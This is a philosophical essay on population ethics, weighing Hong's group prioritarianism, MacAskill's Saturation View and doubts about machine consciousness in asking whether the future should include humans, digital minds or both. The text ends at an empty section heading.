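Hong suggests looking for features that help explain vast differences in well-being. Race and gender can qualify, but the number of hairs on someone's head and the first letter of their surname do not. Being a super-beneficiary easily qualifies, since it explains why one group is so much better off. But he doesn't think groups have to differ in well-being. Cantonese speakers in China may count as a separate group even if they are as well off as everyone else. Likewise, he thinks that humans living among a large population of AIs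 that are no better off than they are should get special priority as a minority, for example through human schools and planets where humans can live.

The suggestion would allow trivial groups, such as all the people who have exactly as much well-being as Bob. Their shared level of well-being trivially explains why they are better or worse off than others. If no two people are equally well off, each such group has only one member, so allowing these groups would turn the theory back into ordinary prioritarianism. Hong replies that this shows only that we need a better theory of groups.

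Hong compares his position with David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. According to Lewis, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. But we need our judgements about counterfactuals to decide which measure of similarity to use. Suppose the US president had pressed the nuclear launch button during the Korean War. A world in which the button malfunctioned would look much more like ours than one with a nuclear war, but it seems false that the button would have malfunctioned. So we keep that judgement and reject the measure of similarity that conflicts with it. He thinks we should settle which groups matter in the same way, by asking whether moving welfare to a group would make things better because of who its members are. Moving welfare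 to the people who match Bob obviously would not make things better for that reason.

Hong used to be more pessimistic about finding a general theory. In June 2023 he posted a draft of the paper for feedback on the online forum LessWrong, under the initials FSH. In it he doubted that any good theory of groups exists, because he expected some irrelevant group to satisfy whatever principles we come up with. In the published paper, he leaves the theory for others to work out.

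The comparison with Lewis suggests that the argument may be circular. If we decide which groups matter by asking which distributions are better, we can't then use those groups to show that humans should keep a share. A total utilitarian who sees nothing wrong with replacing humanity can deny that humans are a group that matters. The best reply is probably to use other cases to work out which groups matter, then apply the results to humans. For instance, anyone who agrees that polar bears are a group that matters has some reason to think that humans are too.

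But if species count, different kinds of digital mind probably count as well. Suppose there are 100 kinds, all equally efficient. With the logarithm, every group gets the same amount of resources, so humans get 1/101, or about 1%, instead of half. With the square root, their share falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. Dividing humans into 100 groups would restore the original shares. Someone could therefore favour one side by finding more distinctions within it, and designers of digital minds could create new distinctions on purpose.

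Whether uploads count as human also matters. Hong's formula adds up well-being within each group, so within the human group it has the same implications as the total view. If uploads count as human and need far fewer resources than biological people, the whole human share should go to uploads, and the human group would survive with no biological humans in it.

### Creating new groups

Without a further principle, Hong's theory would imply that creating groups can make a society better. In his example, a single group has 1,000 units of well-being. People begin to oppress its bald members slightly, which splits the group in two, leaving the bald people with just under 500 units and the others with 500. If the bald group has 499 units, the square-root formula gives the divided society a value of 44.7, compared with 31.6 before the split. The bald group would have to lose more than 414 of its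 500 units for the divided society to have a lower value than the original one.

Hong calls this result ridiculous and avoids it with the strong group-affecting principle, which makes worlds containing different groups incomparable. He adapts Narveson's slogan to say that we should be "in favor of making groups happy, but neutral about making happy groups". Under this principle, creating super-beneficiaries would not make the world better, however happy they were.

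The principle has two drawbacks. Oppression that creates a new group no longer makes the world better, but, as Hong admits, it doesn't make the world worse either. The principle also doesn't rank good new groups above bad ones. If engineers could create either a kind of digital mind that was always happy or a different kind that was always miserable, the two outcomes would be incomparable.

It may also seem that Hong can no longer condemn replacement, because a world with only super-beneficiaries contains different groups from a world with both. He answers this in a footnote. Humanity already exists, so every future open to us is part of a history that includes humans. We can choose between three:

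- humans never create super-beneficiaries
- humans and super-beneficiaries live together
- super-beneficiaries replace humans, who die out.

The first future is incomparable with the other two. But both groups exist at some point in the second and third, so Hong can compare those two and say that replacement is worse. Strong person-affecting views don't imply that replacement is worse when the missing humans would have been new people.

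The answer works only if humans and super-beneficiaries can live together. Suppose humans knew that any super-beneficiaries they created would let humanity die out. They would then be choosing between the first future and the third. Hong's principle implies that neither is worse, so it would give humans no reason to refuse to create their replacements. A more moderate principle might be that a world is worse if an existing group loses and no existing group gains. This would count against replacement here, but it would also need a criterion for when a group that splits in two still exists.

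Hong considers a weaker principle, under which effects on groups are only one of several things that make a world better or worse. Splitting a society through oppression would then be worse overall, because it lowers total and average well-being. But replacing humans with super-beneficiaries raises both, so it might be better overall even though it harms the human group. Hong chooses the strong principle "in the interests of humanity", which is a reason to hope the principle is true but not much evidence that it is.

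The draft is more confident and has only the strong principle, which it defends with an example that the published paper leaves out. Suppose that if we use up resources now, a new species of insect will evolve, and if we conserve them, a new species of bird will evolve instead. Both would have lives worth living, but the birds' lives would be better. FSH sees no reason to give up our own well-being so that birds exist instead of insects. This is the non-identity problem with species in place of people, and many readers will probably share his reaction. They may feel differently if the choice is between two kinds of digital mind with rich inner lives, one of which would live far better than the other.

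Hong also considers a new version of the replacement argument in which each human gives way to ten super-beneficiaries who form a new group. The strong principle makes each outcome incomparable with the one before, so no replacement makes things better or worse. He considers the problem moot because society would have to treat every set of newcomers completely differently to make them a new group. This reply seems to conflict with his earlier suggestion that a difference in the capacity for well-being can separate humans from super-beneficiaries. If it can, engineers could presumably create new groups by varying the design, without any difference in social treatment.

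### The weight of the past

Parfit objected that the average view makes the value of having a child depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. If they were much happier than anyone since, every later life lowers the average, so continuing the human race makes things worse.

Group prioritarianism has a similar implication. Hong imagines that we can give a chocolate bar to either Asim, who is Egyptian, or Brandon, who is not, and that the two are equally well off. If a golden age in ancient Egypt left Egyptians with more total well-being than Brandon's group, the theory implies that Brandon should get the bar. Hong thinks this is less troubling than Parfit's case, because giving the bar to either man is still an improvement and nobody's continued existence makes the world worse. He also considers the dependence on history an advantage, because the theory couldn't support reparations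 without it.

The second reply is convincing when one group has wronged the other, but nobody wronged Brandon. In criticizing a different theory, Tarsney and colleagues allow that the value of a benefit to one person can plausibly depend on how well others are doing if they have a morally significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. Ancient Egyptians have no obvious relationship of this kind with Asim. Tarsney and colleagues add that such relationships don't sort people neatly into groups. For example, Ann may trade with Ben, and Ben with Carl, while Ann and Carl have nothing to do with each other.

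If the past counts, it also changes how much future humans should get. Hong's calculation starts both groups at zero, but humans have a long history and digital minds have almost none. Let *H* be the well-being of past humans, on the same scale as before, so *H* = 100 means past humans had as much well-being as future humans could get from all future resources. With *k* at 1,000, the best future shares are as follows.

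| *H* | Humans' share with the square root | Humans' share with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 45% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

With the square root, future humans get nothing once *H* reaches 0.1, because humanity has already had its ideal share. The total well-being of past humans might be negligible in a civilisation spread over many galaxies, but it probably wouldn't be in one confined to Earth. Counting the past also removes the logarithm's infinite penalty for extinction, since humanity's total stays above zero after the last human dies. Hong could avoid these results by counting only future well-being, but then he would lose his explanation of reparations.

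### People who change groups

Tarsney and colleagues show that adding up each generation's average well-being can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. Suppose two people with well-being of 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one with 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born in the second period instead, and everyone loses 1 unit. The first period's average is then 30 and the second's is 15, for a sum of 45. The theory ranks the second outcome higher, although the same three people exist and are all worse off.

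Hong adds up totals instead of averages, but his theory can give the same kind of result. Suppose 100 people speak a majority language and four speak a minority language, and everyone has a well-being of 100. If we take the square root of each group's total well-being and add the results, the value is 100 + 20 = 120. If twenty people switch to the minority language and the disruption lowers everyone's well-being by 1, the value rises to about 138. The strong group-affecting principle doesn't prevent this, because both groups exist before and after the change.

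Uploading could have the opposite effect. Take a world with 100 humans at a well-being of 1 and 999,000 super-beneficiaries at 100, which is close to the best mixture for a civilisation with 100,000 units of resources. One human uploads, joins the digital group and becomes as happy as its other members, and nobody else is affected. With the square root, the human group's contribution falls by about 0.050 and the digital group's rises by 0.005, so Hong's formula ranks the outcome lower. This violates the Pareto principle, on which a change that is better for someone and worse for no one is always an improvement.

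Tarsney and colleagues say the mistake in their case is to treat birth cohorts as if they had interests apart from those of their members. They accept that some organised groups, such as clubs and corporations, may matter in their own right, but not that a mere collection of people born in a certain period does. Humanity as a whole is much less organised than a club. Hong says that group welfare is distinct from individual welfare, yet his formula calculates it by adding up the welfare of individuals. He still needs to explain why fairness is owed to the group as well as to the people in it.

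### Small groups and badly off people

A group can have little total well-being because it is small, not because its members are badly off. Hong raises this problem himself in his case "Neglect the masses". A handful of royals live fabulously well, while an astronomically large population has lives barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the well-being of everyone in the masses or create one more royal with a life that is just okay. If the masses are numerous enough, they have more total well-being than the royals, and Hong says that a sufficiently concave *g* then favours creating the royal.

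This result requires *e* to be above 1, and neither of the functions he uses is that concave. With the logarithm, doubling the masses' well-being adds ln(2), or about 0.69, and adding a royal matches that only if it doubles the royals' total. With the square root, doubling the masses' well-being adds more value the more of them there are. But suppose *e* is 2, the royals have 1,000 units of well-being between them, the masses have 10 million, and the new royal would have 50. Creating the royal is then about 950 times as good as doubling the masses' well-being. The functions that give humans most of the resources therefore also have this implication.

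Lower values of *e* produce a milder version, which affects Hong's first motivating case. Suppose the privileged candidate comes from a small elite with 100,000 units of well-being in total, and the marginalised candidate from a large majority with a million. Giving the job to the privileged candidate is then about three times as good as giving it to the marginalised one under the square root, and ten times as good under the logarithm.

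Hong offers two replies. The one that seems more promising is to change how we measure a group's welfare, using the variable-value view that the philosopher Thomas Hurka defended in 1982. A vast population of barely happy people would then have low group welfare and therefore high priority. This view also helps humans even without a concave *g*. If there is a limit to how much extra members can add, further digital minds eventually add less value than the first few humans would. But the usual difficulties of variable-value views then arise within each group, so adding a happy but below-average human could make things worse.

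His other reply is to accept the verdict. Humans are few compared with insects, he says, and a rule that always favoured the larger group might require us to give insects everything. A rule that always favoured the group with the highest average well-being would give everything to super-beneficiaries. Hong considers his theory a reasonable middle ground between the two. He also accepts that it can favour a small gain for someone well off over a large gain for someone worse off, since otherwise a huge population of digital minds slightly less happy than humans could claim all our resources. With the square root, if there were a million digital minds at a well-being of 0.5 and 100 humans at 1, a unit of well-being would count about 71 times as much if it went to a human, even though the humans were twice as well off.

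The same priority for groups with less total well-being would work against humans when the first super-beneficiaries arrived. Suppose there are 8 billion humans with a well-being of 1 each and 1,000 super-beneficiaries with 100 each. On the total view, a unit of resources does 1,000 times as much good for the super-beneficiaries, because they use it more efficiently. On Hong's theory with the square root, it does about 283,000 times as much good, because their group also has far less total well-being. With the logarithm, it does 80 million times as much. Humans would fare better under group prioritarianism than under the total view only after digital minds had more total well-being than humans.

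## Does valuing variety favour a world with both?

Another objection to a digital-only world is that it might contain very few kinds of life. William MacAskill builds a theory on this objection in an April 2026 Forethought draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney. He starts from the two worlds described earlier: Variety, where people lead excellent and very different lives, and Homogeneity, where the same number of people are all copies of the best-off person in Variety.

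MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but he shows that Pareto and anonymity, which almost all prominent theories accept, together imply that it is worse. Suppose Variety contains three people, with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10.

1. Raise the first two people to 10 and keep their lives as different as before. By Pareto, the new world is better than Variety, since two people gain and nobody loses.
2. The three copies in Homogeneity also have 10 each. By anonymity, Homogeneity is exactly as good as the new world, since the welfare levels are the same.
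3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

When the welfare levels are 10, 10 and 10, a formal welfarist cannot count any other difference between the lives, whether she adds welfare up, averages it or cares about equality. For the same reason, she cannot count it in a world's favour that some of its members are human.

A reader of Forethought's summary asks whether several very different minds might be equally efficient. If so, a formal welfarist would be indifferent between a mixture of them and endless copies of one.

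### Is variety good in itself?

MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight so wonderful that we would give up years of ordinary happy life for it. A second moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so a civilisation endlessly repeats the second and nobody ever experiences the first. He regards this as a tremendous loss. He also points out that the first instance of something often seems especially valuable. Michelangelo's *David* seems worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. As MacAskill notes, Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas and Leibniz all discussed versions of the idea that variety is valuable, and much of the interest came from the puzzle of why God would create so many kinds of being.

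His other main argument starts from a single life. Someone who could live for an extremely long time would probably choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Utilitarians tend to think the boundaries between persons don't matter much morally, so if they want variety within a life, they have some reason to want it across lives.

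Readers of Forethought's replies to comments question this step. One says that if he had no memory of either experience, he would choose the better one, however often he had already had it. Another says that we judge a single life as a whole, in a way that we don't judge a collection of lives. These objections seem strong. A person with a varied life lives through all of it and can look back on it, but nobody lives through every life in Variety. If an observer did live through them all and remembered each one, the variety might be good for her, but only because of memories that no one in Variety has. If she forgot each life before the next began, it is much less clear that she should want them to differ.

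We could also explain the intuition without assuming that variety is good in itself. Variety helps people explore and learn, and since we are unsure what is valuable, a varied future is more likely to contain something valuable. MacAskill accepts both points but still finds Homogeneity worse when he sets them aside. He admits that his theory probably won't persuade people who don't share this reaction.

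Perhaps variety matters because it makes individuals better off. A reader of MacAskill's replies suggests that relationships may be part of well-being, and that a relationship with one's own clone may be worth less than one with someone different. Another reader, responding to Forethought's summary, argues that everyone in Homogeneity would be radically deceived, because they are copies of the best-off person in Variety, whose friends don't exist in Homogeneity. On a desire theory or an objective list theory, the copies would then be much worse off than the original, and the thought experiment would assume a level of welfare that they could not have.

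If this is right, the best world might consist of copies of a whole community rather than of one person. The first reader finds endless copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than endless copies of an individual. But this gives little reason to include humans, since digital minds could form varied communities without them. It would favour including humans only if relationships with humans in particular made digital minds' lives better.

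### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View makes the value of variety precise. MacAskill imagines all possible types of experience as points on a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience's type includes its emotional quality (such as awe or cosiness), its complexity, the senses involved and what it represents, but not how good it is for the person having it.

Each good experience adds "intensity" to the landscape in proportion to its welfare, most strongly at its own type and less at similar types. A saturation function then turns the intensity at each point into value. This function is concave, so each further unit of intensity adds less value than the one before, and the value at each point has an upper limit. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel lit by many tiny lamps, where more current brightens a patch by less and less and can never push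 it past a certain brightness.

Bad experiences work the same way on a separate map. In symbols, the value of a world is

∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*s*,

where *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point *s*, φ is the saturation function, which rises from 0 towards 1, and *C*(*s*) is the most value that the point can contribute. Variable-value views also make extra lives count for less as a population grows, but they ignore what the lives are like. Hong's theory applies a concave function to the total welfare of each group, whereas MacAskill applies one to each region of similar experiences and adds a ceiling.

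MacAskill keeps restricted versions of Pareto and anonymity. Under restricted Pareto, one world is better than another if both contain the same individuals with the same types of experience, and some individuals are better off in it and none are worse off. Under restricted anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they match in both welfare levels and types of experience. The proof about Homogeneity fails under these versions because it compares worlds with different types of experience.

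MacAskill illustrates the theory with a landscape of cells in a three-by-three grid. The central cell is for experiences of very low welfare, which add intensity only to that cell. The other eight are for better or worse experiences, which spread their intensity equally over their own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. The saturation function is *x*/(*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

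Suppose two "red" experiences have welfare levels of 3 and 5, a "purple" one has 6, and a "turquoise" one has −4. Red is in a corner, purple is next to it on the edge, and turquoise is in another corner.

- Red's 8 units spread over four cells, adding 2 to each.
- Purple's 6 units spread over six cells, adding 1 to each. Four of these cells already have 2 from red.
- Four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, for a value of 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
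- Turquoise adds a negative intensity of 1 to four cells, for a value of −2.

The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

A monoculture on an edge cell can reach only six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains, and on a corner cell it stays below 4. A world with plenty of every good type can approach 9. A world containing only barely good experiences stays below 1, which is how the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Because no world can be worth more than 9, someone who can have a world worth 4.5 for certain should not risk getting nothing for a better one unless the chance of success is above one half.

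### How much would humans get?

As an invented example, suppose there are only two types of experience, one human and one digital, and neither adds intensity to the other. Each has the saturation function *x*/(*x* + 1). The civilisation has 100 units of resources, and *k* is 1,000. If humans get *x* units, the value of the world is

*x*/(*x* + 1) + 1,000(100 − *x*)/(1,000(100 − *x*) + 1).

| Humans' share of resources | Value |
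|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.91 |
| 50% | 1.98 |
| 97% | 1.99 |
| 100% | 0.99 |

The best mixture gives humans about 97% of resources and is worth almost twice as much as either uniform world. Humans get so much because digital minds need very few resources to come close to their limit of 1, and giving them more would add little value. The exact share matters little, since humans could give up nearly half of all resources with hardly any loss of value.

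This depends on the civilisation being rich. With only 0.01 units of resources, everything should go to digital minds. They turn it into 10 units of welfare, and extra resources are still about eight times as valuable to them as to humans. Humans should start to receive resources only when the civilisation has about 0.03 units, enough to bring the digital type to about 97% of its limit. With 0.1 units, humans should get 67% of the resources.

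The example also assumes only one type of digital experience. If there are many types, all equally efficient and too different to overlap, each has to come within about 3% of its limit before any resources go to humans. With 100 units of resources, this is impossible if there are more than about 3,300 digital types. MacAskill suspects that coming close to the best possible world would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If digital minds could have most of these more efficiently than humans, a civilisation might run out of resources long before it had a reason to support any humans.

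The shape of the saturation function also matters. MacAskill wants the value in a region to grow almost in proportion to welfare until it nears its limit, so that his theory agrees with the total view in ordinary cases. One function he suggests is *x*/(1 + *x*^*p*)^(1/*p*). With *p* at 10, this function is still linear to within about one part in 10,000 halfway to its limit. In the two-type example, humans would then get nothing until the digital type had reached 99.98% of its limit. Making the theory more plausible in everyday cases in this way therefore delays the point at which it favours humans.

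### Digital minds with human experiences

The most important assumption is that digital minds cannot have the human type of experience. Suppose they can, and are just as efficient at it. A world that gives 50 units to digital minds of the human type and 50 to digital minds of the other type then has a value of 1.99996, compared with 1.98946 for the best mixture that includes biological humans. The digital-only world is again the best.

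Valuing variety in this sense is a reason to include humanlike experience, but not human beings in particular. MacAskill's list of what makes up a type doesn't include what a mind is made of or where it came from. If an upload hears music exactly as a human does, the two experiences have the same type, and the one that takes fewer resources to produce is the better use of them. Humans would add almost no value even if they used no resources that digital minds needed. In this example, one unit of human welfare would raise the world's value by about four ten-billionths, whereas on the total view it would count in full.

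Biological humans would still matter if they could have some experiences that digital minds could not. Suppose digital minds miss only a small region of human experience, worth at most 0.01, compared with 1 for each of the other two regions. The best mixture still gives humans about 61% of the 100 units, because the other regions are nearly full, but this raises the world's value by only about 0.5%. Anyone relying on this argument would need a reason to think that such experiences exist and that no engineer could reproduce them.

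The theory could also include embodiment or origin in the type, so that a life in a living body, or one descended from earlier humans, counts as a different type from a perfect simulation of it. This fits better if the theory ranks whole lives or achievements instead of experiences. MacAskill leaves the choice open but leans away from whole lives. If whole lives counted, the theory would favour helping people with unusual lives over people with conventional ones, even when the people with conventional lives were worse off and would gain more.

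MacAskill also says that we need not read much metaphysics into types and distances, and can choose them to fit our considered judgements about value. We could therefore count embodiment as a difference between types, but this weakens the argument for a world with both. Someone who does so because she thinks human bodies matter has assumed what she wanted the theory to show. Hong's theory had a similar difficulty over which groups count.

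The Saturation View is no more favourable to a human-only world. In his replies, MacAskill says that even a joyful and highly diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were inspired by or derived from human ones. Such a future would leave out the forms of life furthest from ours, including AI and alien-like ones. The theory therefore gives defenders of humanity a reason to welcome strange digital minds, but it doesn't guarantee that humans will be included too.

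### Do duplicate minds add value?

All this assumes that copies of a mind have separate experiences. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006) defends this assumption, which it calls Duplication. The alternative, Unification, is the view that two brains in identical states share a single experience. Bostrom argues that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason against making the copy. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already, and under Unification nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure. Bostrom adds that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

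Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks instead how much a repeated life is worth, even if it is a separate life. He imagines that Alice and several other 21-year-olds are dying, and that we can scan their brains in time. We can then run *N* different people's lives on computers, or run Alice's life *N* times. The computers are isolated, every run of Alice's life is identical, and no copy knows about the others. Kent distinguishes the intuition that running Alice's life again adds no value ("replication futility") from the intuition that running it *N* times is worth less than running *N* different lives ("replication inferiority"). He finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion Alices would be less good than a billion different people.

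Kent then supposes that the copies are not quite identical. In one, perhaps, a dot in Alice's visual field is briefly a slightly different shade. It would be strange if so small a change gave an otherwise worthless copy the full value of a new life, so he thinks that whatever we say about exact copies should very nearly hold for close ones too. MacAskill agrees, and for this reason doesn't base his theory on Unification. Adding up experiences under Unification would favour a vast number of lives that differ only trivially, rather than the diversity he wants.

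| View | Value of a second, exact copy | Value of a copy with one trivial difference |
|---|---|---|
| Total view with Duplication | Full | Full |
| Total view with Unification | None | Full |
| Replication futility | None | Almost none |
| Saturation View | Almost full, but less after many copies | Almost full, but less after many copies |

Duplication, which is about how many experiences there are, is compatible with the Saturation View, which is about how much value each experience adds to the world. Someone can accept that a trillion copies have a trillion experiences and still think that the last experience adds very little.

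Kent also gives a reason to expect variety and efficiency to conflict in practice. Engineers would need to scan and optimise only one brain to make any number of copies, whereas each different person would need a new scan and more work. So *k* could be higher for copies than for a varied population of digital minds. This would favour including humans only if *k* for the varied population fell below 1.

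Similarity can count against humans. Kent notes that people resemble one another, whereas Nozick's utility monster is unique, so giving less weight to similar lives strengthens the case for giving the monster resources. He strongly cautions against applying such ideas to people alive today, because measures of how alike people are could become a thinly disguised way to dehumanise some groups. He suggests treating any two living humans, for practical purposes, as infinitely far apart on any such measure. On the Saturation View, this would put each person in a region of their own, but uploads might claim the same treatment.

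### Does anyone benefit from the variety?

In a comment on Forethought's summary, Elliott Thornley says he finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody's life better, and he asks what we could say to that person. He quotes Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which says the question about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?", not how interesting it is to look at.

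MacAskill replies that his claim was always about the pattern of value in the world. A strict Pareto principle also rules out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment apart from their effects on welfare, and many people believe in such value. Burch-Brown and Archer, for example, hold that biodiversity is valuable in itself as well as for its effects. MacAskill also returns to the case of a single life. Someone who chooses varied experiences over repeating her best moment could complain, at some times, that she isn't getting the best moment. MacAskill thinks this complaint misses the point, because her life as a whole is richer.

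The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less attractive to welfarists, who wanted to explain the value of the future by how well individuals' lives go. Suppose a world has many digital minds and one human with a well-being of 1, whose type of experience nobody else has. On this theory, the world's value is about 1.5. If she uploads, her experience becomes the digital type and she is 100 times happier, the world's value falls by a third, to about 1, even though nobody is worse off.

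Another reader of Forethought's summary objects that one person's tiny new pleasure, such as the first sweet anyone ever ate, could outweigh vast amounts of familiar bliss. With *x*/(*x* + 1), a new pleasure of 0.001 is about 2,000 times as valuable as adding a million units of bliss to a region that already has a million. Such cases will be rare if saturation sets in only after astronomical numbers of similar experiences, as MacAskill proposes, but a civilisation that makes endless copies of digital minds might well reach those numbers.

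The Pareto principle has less force in the choice between the three worlds, because a mixed world and a digital-only world would mostly contain different individuals. A digital mind that is never created is not made worse off because a human exists instead. The Pareto objection applies fully once digital minds exist and would have to give up welfare to keep humans in the world for the sake of variety.

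Thornley's challenge would have an answer if the inhabitants themselves valued variety. MacAskill imagines many future beings who pursue the best possible life and converge on the same one. If they value variety, they might all prefer an agreement under which different groups live differently. On a desire theory, the agreement could be good for them as well as improving the overall pattern of lives.

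### Aliens, ancestors and infinite universes

The Saturation View also violates separability, the principle that the value of a change does not depend on people it does not affect. MacAskill thinks this is unavoidable, because whether a life adds variety depends on what other lives there are. He cites a result by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given standard technical assumptions, only critical-level views satisfy separability. The total view is the critical-level view whose level is zero.

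He argues that the violations are milder than on other theories. If two populations have experiences too different to light up any of the same regions, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. Ancient Egyptians or distant aliens therefore matter to our choices only if their experiences resemble those we might create. He thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had existed trillions of times. This is more plausible than the average view, on which the existence of any happy alien could make a human life bad for the world.

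But of all past experiences, those of humans most resemble what future humans would experience. Suppose that, in the two-type example, earlier generations already had 100 units of human welfare. The best mixture still gives humans about 94% of future resources, but a digital-only future is now just 0.2% or so worse, compared with about 50% worse without that history. If saturation is slower, all the humans who have ever lived may have filled only a tiny part of the human region, and humanity's past would then make little difference.

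The problem is much worse if the universe is infinite. A reader of MacAskill's replies points out that if such a universe is varied enough, every possible type of experience already occurs infinitely often. Every region would then be full, so nothing anyone did could improve the world, and losing humanity or all digital minds would make no difference.

In the draft, MacAskill concedes that ours may well be such a universe, and offers two responses. One is to accept that a fully saturated world cannot get better. The other, which he leans towards, is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. Another happy life then always adds value, though only an infinitely small amount in a full region. This may do little to support including humans. If the human and digital regions are equally full, a unit of resources adds 1,000 times as much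 value when it goes to digital minds, so the digital-only future ranks first after all.

The theory does have advantages in other infinite worlds. On the total view, adding a few happy lives to a world with infinite happiness leaves the sum infinite, so it doesn't count as an improvement. On the Saturation View, a world with infinitely many copies of one happy life improves if it gains even a few happy lives of very different types. These could include human lives, as long as the universe did not already contain infinitely many lives like ours.

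### Varied and repeated suffering

Treating bad experiences like good ones has disturbing results. MacAskill compares Diverse Hell, where each of an enormous number of people suffers a different torture, with Uniform Hell, where the same number of people are all copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. This version of the theory can imply that Diverse Hell is worse, although nobody in it suffers more than the people in Uniform Hell. He has a weak intuition that this is right, but many readers don't share it. He points out that the theory could avoid the result by treating all suffering as a single type.

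That would not solve what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. If suffering saturates, adding more makes a world very little worse once it already contains a lot. With *x*/(*x* + 1), the first unit of suffering subtracts 0.5 from a world's value, but going from 99 units to 100 subtracts only about 0.0001. It could then be acceptable to add a great deal of familiar suffering for the sake of one new and barely good life. This is especially worrying for digital minds, since a design that suffers could be copied an enormous number of times. A reader of Forethought's replies similarly infers that factory farming would be less bad than many people think if the animals' experiences are much alike.

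MacAskill considers adding up suffering without any limit while keeping the ceiling on good experiences. Each new victim would then count in full. But there would be no limit to how bad the future could be, only to how good, so even a minuscule chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. Enough barely bad lives could also outweigh any number of blissful ones. He prefers to let suffering saturate only at astronomical numbers, so that additional suffering would rarely count for little, though it still could in principle. He calls the problem of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his theory.

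## How should doubt about machine consciousness and about ethics change the choice?

The rankings so far rest on the assumption that digital minds can have well-being. If they can't, a digital-only world could be like the society that Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children" (*Superintelligence*, 2014), full of economic and technological marvels but with nobody to benefit from them.

This could happen without anyone attacking humanity. If people uploaded their minds and the uploads said they were happy, others would probably follow. The last biological human might upload believing that she was joining billions of happy people, when nobody else could feel anything.

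### Could a computer be conscious?

Computational functionalists think digital minds could be conscious because the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept this view and hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers developed a well-known argument for the view, in which chips that do the same job replace someone's neurons one at a time without changing her behaviour. If consciousness depended on biology, hers would have to fade or vanish while she went on insisting that she felt the same as ever, which seems hard to believe.

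In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation is probably not enough for consciousness. Conventional computers manipulate symbols step by step, and only the order of the steps matters to the computation. Brains also have continuous electromagnetic fields, finely timed signals and chemicals that diffuse freely, and they belong to bodies that keep themselves alive. Seth thinks consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He doesn't rule out conscious artefacts, but he considers them unlikely on AI's current path and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He also thinks people overestimate the chances because language and intelligence accompany consciousness in humans, so they expect the same in machines.

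A simulation keeps the abstract pattern of a process and discards the material, so it can reproduce addition but not rain. Defenders of biological views often point out that a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, and Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reply in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that a simulated calculator really does add. The hurricane example is evidence about consciousness only if we already know that consciousness is more like rain than like addition. Introspection does not seem to help either. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports the philosopher Ned Block's argument that introspection alone cannot tell us whether the "meat" or its computational role matters, and every human has both.

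Experiments might settle some versions of the dispute. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish two kinds of biological view. One says that consciousness needs a kind of information processing that living tissue can do and no machine can. Scientists can test this by finding out which processes affect what people report experiencing. This view is also compatible with functionalism, since it holds that what matters is what the brain does.

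On the other kind of view, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with an equivalent chip, she would give the same answers in every test of consciousness, and someone who held the view could always say she was mistaken. They conclude that the view is scientifically inert, though they admit it could be true.

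Some of the doubt about digital minds may be permanent, because a hypothesis that makes no predictions can't be tested. A scientist can reasonably ignore such a hypothesis, but a civilisation deciding whether to replace its last humans can't, because the hypothesis might be true, and then replacing them would leave no one conscious.

Chandaria and colleagues have tried to quantify doubt about machine consciousness. They sort theories of consciousness into levels of description, according to what consciousness depends on: a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as an organism, or its interaction with an environment. Their model combines a person's confidence in each level with the evidence about a particular system. For current language models, it gives a probability of consciousness from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on the assumptions.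 They stress that this range illustrates the model's sensitivity to those assumptions and is not empirical.

The dispute also affects the efficiency ratio *k*. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone can accept computational functionalism and still deny that today's kinds of digital hardware could be conscious, or reject functionalism and think that suitable digital hardware could be. If conscious machines need special hardware, or something like a metabolism, they may take a lot of resources to maintain and be hard to copy or speed up. The most efficient ways to produce high welfare mostly rely on minds being ordinary software. A biological view therefore lowers the chance that digital minds are conscious and probably also lowers *k* for any artificial minds that are.

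### What experts expect

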